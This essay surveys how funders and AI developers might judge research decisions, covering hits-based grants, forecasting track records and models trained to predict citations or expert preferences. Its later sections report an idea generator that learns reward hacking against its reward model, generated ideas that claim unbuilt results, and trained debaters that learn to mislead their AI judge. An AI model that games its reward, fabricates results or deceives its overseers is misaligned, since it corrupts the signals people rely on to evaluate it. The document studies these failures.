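*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two US funders and provides the best evidence from real research. The NIH usually funds a specific project for three to five years and is unlikely to renew the grant if the project fails. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, funds people instead of projects. It usually appoints them for five years, reviews them leniently the first time and, if it drops them, funds them for another two years.

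The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied mainly on other funders such as the NIH. The HHMI scientists already had stronger records, so the researchers gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled them, then compared how much each group's output changed. They dropped people with no good match, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prizewinners.

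They estimate that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39% and papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. If HHMI had only picked better scientists, we would expect more hits but not more failures, so the extra failures are some of the most convincing evidence that these scientists took more risks.

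The HHMI scientists published at a similar rate to the comparison group for about three years after their appointment, and began to publish more only after four or five. A funder who compared the programmes after three years would have concluded that tolerating failure made no difference.

HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, however, and may be good at spotting people who are about to do something new. Its scientists also had more money, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Azoulay and colleagues accept that the results may not apply to less exceptional scientists, or to a much larger programme that couldn't provide the same expert feedback. The study compares bundles of policies, so it can't show how much of the effect came from tolerating failure.

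### Can "hits-based" excuse any failure?

A funder could make careless grants, watch them all fail and explain that most good bets fail too. Open Philanthropy's essay makes this excuse easier to use, because it tells staff not to insist on strong evidence, defer to experts or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. It also predicts that many outsiders will think Open Philanthropy's decisions are poor. The essay distinguishes this approach from arrogance by asking staff to study the case against their ideas and admit their uncertainty, but outsiders can't easily check how well they do this. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How many hits does hits based giving get* therefore proposed studying that question.

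The excuse is much weaker if the funder states the odds beforehand. Suppose a funder claims that each bet has an independent 5% chance of success, and a sceptic thinks it equally likely that the claim is right or that the bets have no chance. One failure lowers the sceptic's probability that the claim is right from 50% to 49%, but 20 failures in a row lower it to 26%. A funder who promises only "a small chance of a huge success" can't be checked this way, because the promise doesn't give specific odds.

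Open Philanthropy asks its staff to attach probabilities to predictions about grants. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff had made 2,850 of these predictions, of which 743 had been scored as true or false. The scored predictions had an average squared error of 0.217, slightly better than the 0.250 from answering 50% every time. Staff were overconfident when they felt almost certain, but the evidence is only eight predictions. Events to which they gave a chance of 10% or less, averaging 6%, happened 12% of the time, so on these questions at least, staff didn't overstate the chances of unlikely events.

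These forecasts were mostly about milestones, such as whether a grantee would hire staff or open an office, and a funder could predict those correctly without ever having a hit. Only 13% were about outcomes four or more years away. Some depended on the funder's own opinion, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew the grant, and staff usually scored their own predictions.

Milestones are more useful when they come with a stopping rule. Take 100 of the bets from the earlier example, which together cost 100 and return 500 on average. Suppose the funder spends the first 0.2 of each bet's cost of 1 on a pilot. The pilots rule out 75 of the 95 failures and none of the five successes, so the funder completes only 25 bets and the total cost falls from 100 to 40. But if the pilots also rule out one of the successes, the funder loses a return of 100 to save about 61. A stopping rule for risky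 research must therefore rarely stop a project that would have succeeded. A two-year deadline would have stopped many of the slow successes described earlier.

Forgiving early failures seems to work best when people know that their later results will count. In Ederer and Manso's experiment, 82% of the people whose pay depended on their results in the last ten periods kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with only 55% of those on a fixed wage, who could fail in all 20 periods without losing pay.

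A funder can also publish its overall record. Berger (2025), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that after ten years, the funder's early grants were old enough to show material signs of impact. Berger later looked back on more than $4 billion of grants in an article for Stanford Social Innovation Review. One success was the funder's early support for campaigners for more housing, who helped win a major change to California's zoning law a decade later. Berger regrets not funding work on lead poisoning sooner, and says the world's response to COVID-19 was "deeply suboptimal" despite the funder's earlier grants for biosecurity.

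Berger also changed his mind about risk. He once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, and now thinks they can be anywhere in between. Coefficient Giving expects some of its grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. A long run of complete failures would contradict this expectation, which makes it easier to check than the 2016 claim that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail.

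But Berger chose these examples, so they don't show how often the funder's grants succeed. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, he admits that for years he struggled to describe the funder's track record clearly, and mentions a short summary of its biggest wins. To judge the portfolio, readers would also need the failures, the total cost and the chance of success that staff gave each grant at the start.

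*ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's review of its small grants programme, discusses individual projects, including ones that went badly. One grant supported a campaign to change how Seattle votes. The proposal failed, but a rival proposal that opponents had put forward as a distraction unexpectedly passed. Seattle got a more interesting voting system, though perhaps not a better one, and the review raises the question of whether this counts as a success. That question has to be settled before the programme can calculate its hit rate.

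## How many resolved decisions would it take to recognise good judgment?

After defining success, a funder still has to work out whether its hit rate reflects good judgment or luck. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

Suppose, generously, that an adviser chooses between pairs of research directions and somebody can eventually tell which direction in each pair was better. After n decisions, a guesser's share of correct choices varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. To keep false alarms at 5%, counting unusually bad records as well as good ones, a reviewer credits the adviser with skill only if the share is at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. An adviser whose true hit rate is p will pass that bar 80% of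 the time if p is 0.84 of the adviser's own standard errors above it. The gap between p and 50% has to cover both distances:

p − 0.5 = 1.96 × 0.5/√n + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))/√n

Solving for n gives the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency:

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

| True hit rate | Independent decisions needed | Years at five resolved decisions a year |
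|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 9 |
| 60% | 194 | 39 |
| 55% | 783 | 157 |

With 47 decisions, the adviser must get at least 31 right to pass. A guesser does this about 2% of the time, and an adviser with a true hit rate of 70% does it about 78% of the time. Halving the adviser's edge over chance roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. The formula is an approximation, and a correction that NIST also gives would add between 5 and 20 decisions to each row.

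Five resolved decisions a year is a lot for one person. The laboratory with 20 researcher-years makes one such decision every two years, so it would need 94 years to make even 47.

These standards are stricter than a laboratory needs if it only has to pick between two advisers. If one is right 60% of the time and the other is guessing, and the laboratory picks whoever did better over 20 decisions, it will choose the better adviser about 74% of the time. But a short record is weak evidence of whether a particular adviser has any skill. The 60% adviser would typically get 12 out of 20 right. If half of all advisers are that good and the other half are guessing, this record raises the probability that the adviser is skilled from 50% to only 60%.

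### Rare successes and shared causes

A hits-based funder expects most of its good choices to fail, so it has to count big successes. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 5% rate takes about 185 bets, or 37 years at five bets a year. A funder with the 10% rate has a 12% chance of having no successes after 20 bets, compared with the earlier 36% for the 5% rate. Average returns this skewed are no steadier. For the earlier bet with a 5% chance of returning 100, the expected average over 20 bets is 5, with a standard error of 4.9.

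All these figures assume independent decisions. If the decisions come in groups of ten that share a cause, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, then by the earlier formula for correlated bets the adviser needs

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

times as many. The 60% adviser then needs 718 decisions, which would take 144 years. If every decision in an adviser's career has a correlation of 0.3 with every other, the whole record can never be worth more than about 3.3 independent decisions.

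Shared causes also help forecasters who gamble. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hidden coin toss determines whether a series of later tosses will come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster gives heads 50% every time and averages −0.69 per toss on a logarithmic score, where zero is perfect. A forecaster who guesses the hidden toss and forecasts accordingly averages −0.64 if the guess is right and −0.87 if it is wrong. Gambling is worse on average, but if two forecasters gamble on opposite sides, one of them will nearly always beat the honest forecaster over a long series. The paper also cites the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the chance that each answer was right.

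The outcomes of many AI research decisions might depend on the same unknown, such as whether future systems resemble today's language models. Advisers who bet everything on one answer will have either the best records or the worst, so a funder that promotes the adviser with the best record may be promoting someone who gambled and got lucky.

Picking the best of many records is risky even when nobody gambles. If 100 people guess on 20 decisions each, with a 50% chance of being right each time, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them gets 15 or more right. A single adviser with a true hit rate of 60% gets 15 or more right only about 13% of the time.

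### The decisions that resolve first

Decisions that resolve early are not typical of the rest. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone collecting resolved questions in 2025 could find this one only if the answer was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting benchmark, and 10% in another, had a similar flaw.

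Research has the same problem. The question "Will direction A lead to an approved drug by 2040?" can resolve as yes at any time, but it can't resolve as no before 2040 unless everyone gives up on A. An adviser who answers yes to every question like this could have a perfect record for years. A funder that stops weak projects early will see the opposite bias, because its first results will mostly be failures.

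Collecting more decisions that resolve quickly won't correct an adviser's measured hit rate if the adviser does worse on decisions that resolve slowly. Suppose an adviser makes 100 decisions and is right on 80% of the 30 that resolve quickly but only 50% of the 70 that resolve slowly. The hit rate would be 80% in the early record but 59% across all 100 decisions. Adding another thousand quick decisions would make the early estimate more precise, but it would still be about 80%.

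Many decisions also never resolve clearly. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more and found few. One forecast from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access", which could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. A 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over was precise, but the two sources for checking it disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

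Even a funder that writes its predictions down carefully can leave many of them unscored. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had scored 743 predictions as true or false, but not another 602 that were due. According to Prieto, staff had set aside 115 of these, some of which were too vague to judge. The other 487 were overdue, mainly because staff usually wait to score a prediction until they consider renewing the grant. Prieto warns against treating the unscored predictions as a random sample.

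### Hundreds of short questions, a few long ones

Forecasting researchers avoided the problem of small samples by asking many short-term questions. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community ran competitions in which five university groups forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The rules rewarded accuracy alone, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the project identified "superforecasters", the 2% of its volunteers who consistently did best, and put them in teams.

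This is good evidence that forecasting skill exists and that a long enough record can reveal it. But Muehlhauser points out that most of the project's questions looked only one to six months ahead. At five results a year, a research adviser would need 40 years to collect 200.

Comparisons between AI systems and human forecasters have used about 100 to 300 questions, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). With 100 right-or-wrong answers, a reviewer could reliably distinguish a 64% hit rate from chance, but not a 60% hit rate.

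Much less data exists on long-range forecasts. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997 he put the same question to 34 people and added questions about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last deadline passed in 2022. They used the average squared error, or Brier score, for which lower is better.

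| Topic | Specialists | Educated generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| National borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists clearly did better on nuclear weapons, but expertise made no significant difference on borders. Errors grew with time on both topics, but about two and a half times as fast on borders.

The nuclear result depends on only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The significance test treated 126 combinations of country, survey year and time horizon as separate observations, although the ten-year and 25-year forecasts for Pakistan, for example, are related. The test statistic was 4.5, and about 2 is usually enough for significance. It would fall to roughly 2.6 if the three horizons for a country counted as one observation, and to about 1.9 if all the forecasts about a country from both surveys did. The specialists probably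 did have an advantage, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported statistic suggests.

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that, given one country that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and one that didn't, specialists would assign the first a higher probability of doing so 97% of the time, and generalists 89%. It concludes that the questions were probably easy and the forecasters unusually gifted.

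One event could also have reversed part of the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, compared with 13% for everyone else. The specialists scored better because no war happened, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out before 2007. Similarly, an adviser who dismisses every unlikely research direction will have an excellent record until one of those directions succeeds.

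The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is larger and more recent. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued.

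By the earlier calculation, 38 questions are too few to reliably tell even a 70% hit rate from chance, so small differences in skill could easily have gone unnoticed. Some of the questions were also related. Four asked about AI's progress on benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. These errors may all come from one mistake about the speed of AI progress.

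### Getting more evidence from each decision

Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers can reduce the number of decisions needed. Suppose an adviser is 90% sure in a quarter of cases, and right in 90% of those, but guesses in the rest. The adviser is then right 60% of the time overall. A reviewer who sees only whether each answer was right needs 194 decisions to detect the skill. If the adviser also states probabilities, the reviewer can look at the confident answers alone. Twelve of those are enough, and since they make up a quarter of cases, that takes about 48 decisions.

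This works only if the adviser can tell strong cases from weak ones. Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably well calibrated, meaning events they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time, but their forecasts did little to separate what happened from what didn't. Prieto scores this separation at 0.037 out of a maximum of 0.25. The staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, so they might do better with more effort.

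The choice of score also affects which forecaster looks better. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions has an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is somewhat better than chance on the even questions scores about 0.1, which is better. A funder looking for rare, enormous successes would want the first forecaster. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scores where rare events matter most, because these heavily penalise anyone who gives a tiny probability to something that happens. But Paleka and colleagues show that a few wrongly recorded results can then dominate the score.

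Reviewers can also score the claims behind a decision. In a debate about A and B, each side might predict whether a pilot study will replicate within six months, or whether two other groups will adopt the method within a year. Ten such claims per decision would produce 50 results a year from five decisions, and 194 results in about four years. But claims about the same project often succeed or fail together. If their correlation is 0.3, 50 results provide about as much information as 14 independent ones, and it would take about 14 years to collect the equivalent of 194 independent results.

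The choice also has to depend on whether the claims are true. If a failed pilot would not change anyone's mind about A, correctly predicting the failure is little evidence that an adviser can choose well between A and B. Letting advisers pick the claims is also risky, because they may pick ones that are easy to predict. Open Philanthropy's long-range predictions were about as accurate as its short-range ones, but Prieto suspects that staff attempted long-range predictions only when the subject seemed predictable.

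If 40 organisations each contributed five resolved decisions a year to a shared record, they would have 200 after one year. That might be enough to test a method they all use, such as a particular AI adviser, but it wouldn't identify the people with good judgment in any one organisation. Pooling also assumes that the organisations define success in the same way, report failures as readily as successes, and don't all depend on the same trends. If the correlation between each pair of decisions were just 0.05, the 200 decisions would provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. Combining decisions from unrelated fields would lower the correlation, but a person or AI system that chooses well in medicine may not choose well in computer science.

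Consulting several AI models may not add much independent judgment either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tests whether models from different companies make the same errors, reasoning that three models with correlated errors amount to one. It uses questions that had already been resolved, which quickly gives a model a long record. But all three models were correct and extremely confident on 27% of the 568 questions, so the study flagged those as questions whose answers the models had probably already seen.

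### Does short-range skill carry over to strategy?

Scoring quick claims is useful only if people who are good at short, clear questions are also good at long-range strategy. The nuclear forecasts are somewhat encouraging, because the specialists were ahead at five years and still ahead at 25. But this is only one topic, and on borders the specialists had no early advantage, so those forecasts can't show whether one would last.

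The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters didn't share a particular view of long-term risk, so deferring to them can't settle the dispute about it. Their long-range forecasts may still be better than other people's, but nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, and the institute will then be able to check whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight.

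Even a weak correlation between short-range and long-range forecasting skill would be useful. Suppose it is 0.3, and a funder hires advisers from the top 2% of short-range forecasters. This group averages about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on short-range questions, so we would expect it to average about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean on long-range ones. If the correlation is zero, the funder gains nothing. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes only about 85 people, but researchers would need a good measure of long-range skill, which could require hundreds of long-range results from each person.

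Research strategy also includes work that forecasting tournaments leave out. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that tournament questions, with their clear definitions and deadlines, don't represent the messiness of real situations. In a tournament, somebody else has decided what to ask and what counts as an answer. A research director has to come up with the directions, decide what success would mean for each, and compare very different kinds of results. A good forecaster could help the laboratory estimate the chances that A and B will succeed, but a record of accurate forecasts is no evidence that they would have thought of a better direction C.

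## What can models learn from citations, expert preferences and other stand-ins for outcomes?

A funder would need decades of decisions with known outcomes to recognise good judgment, and training an AI system takes far more examples than that. Developers have therefore turned to proxies, measurable stand-ins for the outcomes that matter. Citations are the obvious choice because databases already record them for millions of papers.

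### Predicting which paper gets more citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers matched by subfield and approximate date. The less cited paper in each pair has at least eight fewer citations than the other and at most 70% as many. A language model reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks a paper. It gets a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

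The best of these judges, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. A pair counted as right only if the judge picked the correct paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. However, a laboratory mostly wants help with closer decisions than these test pairs, which were fairly easy because the winner had at least twice as many citations as the loser and at least 32 more.

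The judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, which is good evidence that it had learned something general. But the team counted those papers' citations in July 2026, when the papers were seven to 19 months old, so the test measures how well the judge predicts early attention. It can't show whether the judge would recognise a "sleeping beauty", a paper that gets little attention for years and is then widely cited. The judge did worse in biology, a field missing from its training data, where it scored 70.6% on 160 pairs.

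*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a reward model that predicts how often a computer science paper is cited from its research goal and main idea. A language model extracted the goal and idea from papers dated 2010 to 2024, leaving out the results. The researchers sorted the papers into five classes by average citations a year, from almost none to 40 or more. The reward model predicted the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training and about 20% for guessing. 90.6% of the reward model's predictions were within one class of the right one.

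Dividing citations by a paper's age doesn't fix the problem of delay. If a paper gets no citations for ten years and then 50 a year, it belongs in the lowest class at age five. By age 15 it has 250 citations, or 16.7 a year, which puts it in the second-highest class.

### From judging ideas to proposing them

Both teams then used their predictor to train a second model that proposes ideas. Tong and colleagues' generator reads a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of them, and an idea's reward is its share of wins:

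r = wins / (G − 1)

where G is the number of ideas. If there are five, an idea that beats three of the other four gets 0.75.

Kale and colleagues' generator first learns to reproduce the published idea when given the goal. It then writes four ideas for each goal. The reward model assigns each idea to a citation class, and the reward rises in equal steps from 0 for the lowest class to 5 for the highest.

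Three other language models, voting by majority, preferred Tong and colleagues' larger trained generator to its untrained version in 81.5% of cases. Much of this improvement did not come from citations. When the team replaced the citation-trained judge with a version of the same model that had not been trained on citations, the generator still won 73.0% of the time. A generator that had not improved would win 50% of the time, so the judge without citation training accounted for 23 of the 31.5 percentage points gained.

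Kale and colleagues asked three GPT models whether each generated idea was impactful compared with the idea in the original paper. By majority vote, 51.7% of the fully trained generator's ideas were, compared with 30.7% before any training and 26.6% after imitation alone. All three evaluators ranked the fully trained generator first, but GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% of its ideas impactful and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%, so the absolute figures mean very little.

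Nobody carried out the research in either study. One idea that Kale and colleagues present as a success, a system for detecting fake faces, is described as achieving "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", though nobody had built it. The generator probably learned to make such claims from published papers, where they are common, and the evaluators evidently didn't penalize it. There is also some evidence that ideas look better before anyone tries them. *IdeaTaste* cites work by Si and colleagues in which the initial advantage of model-written ideas over human ones narrowed once researchers carried them out.

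### What a citation count measures

A paper's citation count depends on how many researchers work in the area as well as on how useful the paper is. Suppose 200 groups work near direction A and 20 work near direction B, and each group cites the main paper in its direction if it finds it useful. If 10% of the groups near A and half of those near B do, A's paper gets 20 citations and B's gets 10. A model trained on many pairs like this will learn to favour crowded areas, where somebody else is most likely to make the discovery anyway. Matching papers by subfield reduces this problem, but a subfield can contain both fashionable and neglected topics.

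Kale and colleagues acknowledge that citations may also reflect institutional advantage and dominant research paradigms, and the Matthew effect gives famous authors more of them. Tong and colleagues controlled for some of these factors using 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer science professor and from the same subfield and quarter, and another 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Citation training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judge isn't simply detecting eminent authors. It could still be detecting fashion, since it picked the paper with more online attention in 86.3% of pairs, though it wasn't trained on that measure.

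The same-professor pairs are probably the closest that citation data come to the laboratory's choice. Write Y₁(A) for what team 1 achieved with direction A, and Y₂(B) for what team 2 achieved with direction B. Comparing their papers gives

Y₁(A) − Y₂(B) = [ Y₁(A) − Y₁(B) ] + [ Y₁(B) − Y₂(B) ]

The first bracket is what team 1 gained by choosing A, which is what an adviser should learn to predict. The second is the difference between the teams, including their money and reputation. When one professor is behind both papers, the second bracket should be smaller, though the students and budgets may still differ. Survivorship bias remains, because directions the professor considered and dropped are missing.

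Other measures of success have the same gap. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 215,928 pairs covering citations, awards, patents, media attention, stars for code, and downloads of datasets and AI models. The delays range from months for a conference's best-paper award to decades for some Nobel Prizes. Both papers in a citation pair must have at least ten citations, and both in a patent pair must have at least five references in patents. A model trained on these pairs therefore learns to tell large successes from smaller ones but never sees a complete failure. Some measures may also be self-fulfilling. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that prize-winning topics attract 37% more new entrants.

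### Asking experts to compare proposals

Experts can compare two directions before anyone has started on either. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models predict such comparisons in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were, with four researchers assigned to each question. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team measured how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two people in the other pair:

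| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Experienced researchers working alone agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion didn't increase agreement overall. Agreement was clear only for preferences that people held strongly after discussion, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons.

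For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs in total. To estimate human performance, they drew a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The proposal with the higher score matched the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. Fable 5 reached 69% when the two proposals answered different questions.

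The filter makes sense for a benchmark, which needs reliable answers. It is more worrying when used to select training data, because it removes the cases that divide experts, and a laboratory that needs a debate about A and B is probably facing such a case.

Agreement is also different from accuracy. If two experts each pick the better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

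a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 68% would then mean that each expert is right 80% of the time, and 53% would mean 62%. But if the experts share a mistaken belief about which methods will work, they can agree every time and always be wrong. Recordings of the discussions suggest that such beliefs influence experts' judgements. About 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which are hard to settle without doing the research.

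A developer can also train a model on one person's preferences. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, and the team trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings. The models correctly ordered 77% and 80% of idea pairs for the researcher whose ratings they were trained on, and 75% for the other researcher. Reward models trained on ratings by three language models were much worse at predicting the two researchers' preferences, scoring between 46% and 67%. Differences in the models' inputs may explain some of that gap, but it is still a reason to be careful about replacing human raters with AI ones.

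Gu and colleagues then trained an idea generator on each reward model. The two researchers preferred its ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much older model than today's best, in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs, and neither result is distinguishable from chance. A more informative test used a generator trained on the reward model that imitated GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the AI raters. Its reward included penalties for ideas that were infeasible, unoriginal or unfaithful to earlier work. A generator trained without those penalties lost 69 of 76 comparisons with the full version, with Terra as the judge. It had presumably learned to produce ideas that scored well on the reward model but that Terra itself rated poorly, which is a form of reward hacking.

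### Comparing models with what researchers do next

Researchers often end a paper by naming what they would study next. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) paired these suggestions with plausible ones from similar papers, making 80 pairs from 19 papers. Eight models saw each pair in both orders and picked the original paper's suggestion both times for between 45.0% and 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. In a small pilot, people saw each pair in only one order and picked the original paper's suggestion 61.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

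A model can disagree with a paper's authors without being wrong, so Trehan and Chopra separately count how often a model chose the alternative in both orders, which was between 15.0% and 36.2% of the time. Those choices often favoured testing whether a result holds at larger scale or in new settings, which can be a good next step. A high score wouldn't prove much either, because the authors' suggestion was closer in wording to the rest of the paper in 80% of pairs, and a program that picked the closer match would have beaten every model.

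*IdeaTaste* compares more than 90,000 research proposals from six models with human papers from 2026. The proposals covered four areas of computer science and were based on literature up to the end of 2025. Their ideas overlapped with those in the human papers about 18% as much as the human papers overlapped with one another. But matching the field is a doubtful measure of quality, since expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to Llama 4 Scout, the model that matched the most human ideas.

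The same reviewers provide some rare evidence about directions that nobody pursued. Blind to authorship, they rated 96 model-written proposals and 96 human papers from 0 to 100 on their chances of success. Proposals that resembled a 2026 paper scored 15 points below the human work, and proposals with no human counterpart scored 26 points below it. *IdeaTaste* concludes that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. That may be true on average, but the reviewers were predicting success, and a reviewer in 1950 would also have given inhibin a low score. The models' proposals may also differ a lot from the ideas that human researchers consider and reject.

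### Teaching with hindsight

Later evidence can help train a judge even if the judge never sees it when making a decision. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a judge this way in four steps, mainly with research in quantum computing.

1. A "student" model judges proposals using only the text and the literature available at the time.
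2. An analyser compares its judgments with reference answers and collects the mistakes.
3. A "teacher" model looks at those mistakes together with the finished papers, later literature and citations, then revises the student's written instructions.
4. A check rejects instructions that give away what happened. The rest take effect only if they improve the student's judgments of other proposals.

The student's parameters never change, so everything it learns is in the instructions. For instance, if a proposal scored highly on novelty because of unsupported claims, the teacher might add an instruction to require evidence of novelty.

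The student scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and generality. Its preference between A and B is then

U = Σ wₖ [ sₖ(A) − sₖ(B) ] + adjustments

where sₖ is the score on criterion k, wₖ is its weight, and the adjustments come from rules for particular situations. A positive U means that A is better. Suppose A leads by two points on novelty and trails by one on importance. With equal weights of 1, U is 1 and A wins. If importance has a weight of 3, U is −1 and B wins. The weights can therefore represent two researchers who agree about the facts but want different things.

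In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, the student matched the reference preference on 66.7% of pairs when the teacher had access to later evidence, and on 53.3% when it didn't. With no revisions, the student matched on 56.7%. Access to later evidence therefore seems to explain the improvement, but the test was probably tiny. All the published scores on this measure are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 pairs, and 66.7% and 53.3% would then be only four pairs apart.

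The reference preferences came from a panel of language models that were given the later evidence. The student therefore learned to predict those models' hindsight judgments, including any hindsight or outcome bias in them. Fan and colleagues also tested the full system on comparisons made by seven quantum researchers. The system learned from 15 comparisons by each researcher and predicted ten more. It scored 0.693, compared with 0.670 without the hindsight procedure, a small difference given only 70 comparisons. When they started from Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge instead, the score was 0.644.

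### Which stand-in is best?

| Stand-in | Delay | Amount collected | Main bias | Evidence about the rejected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Months to decades | 720,341 pairs | Crowded fields, fame and money | None |
| Patents, prizes and downloads | Months to decades | About 173,000 pairs | Publicity and commercial interest | None |
| Experts' comparisons | Hours | 92 pairs after filtering | Beliefs that experts share | Opinion |
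| One researcher's ratings | Hours to days | 2,000 ideas each | Personal preference | Opinion |
| Authors' stated next steps | None once the paper is out | 80 pairs | Staying close to existing work | None |
| What the field published next | About a year | About 11,600 papers | Whatever the field already favours | None |
| Models' judgments with hindsight | Years | Probably few | Hindsight and outcome bias | None |

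Only the experts and individual raters assess both options on equal terms, and they do so without seeing any results. The measures based on results cover only work that somebody did, so nothing in the table supplies Y(B).

Expert comparisons also take a lot of time. At the pace Baig and colleagues planned, their researchers would have spent about 90 hours producing 92 usable pairs. At an hour each, matching the number of citation pairs would take roughly 350 years of full-time work. But adding more citation pairs will not correct a consistent bias toward crowded fields.

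A reasonable compromise would be to train on citations and keep the expert comparisons for testing. If a model keeps getting better at predicting citations while its agreement with experts stays flat, it is probably learning what is fashionable. With only 92 pairs, the measured agreement rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the developer would notice only a large change. The test would also miss any fashion that the experts follow.

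## What do debaters learn when the judge's immediate verdict is the reward?

Citations take years to accumulate, and experts need about an hour to produce one usable comparison. An AI judge can decide a debate in seconds, so developers can collect as many verdicts as their budget allows. In 2026 several teams trained debaters on such verdicts. In the two most successful experiments, the trained models gave more correct answers, but their critics also learned to mislead the judge. The researchers could detect this because they knew the right answers, which nobody has for research directions.

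### Winning the debate and choosing the better direction

Write J for the probability that the judge picks direction A after reading the debate. The debater for A tries to maximise the average value of J, and the debater for B the average value of 1 − J. The laboratory cares about the quality of the decision:

E[ Y(A) − Y(B) | I ]

This appears nowhere in the reward, so it affects the debaters' training only if it affects the judge.

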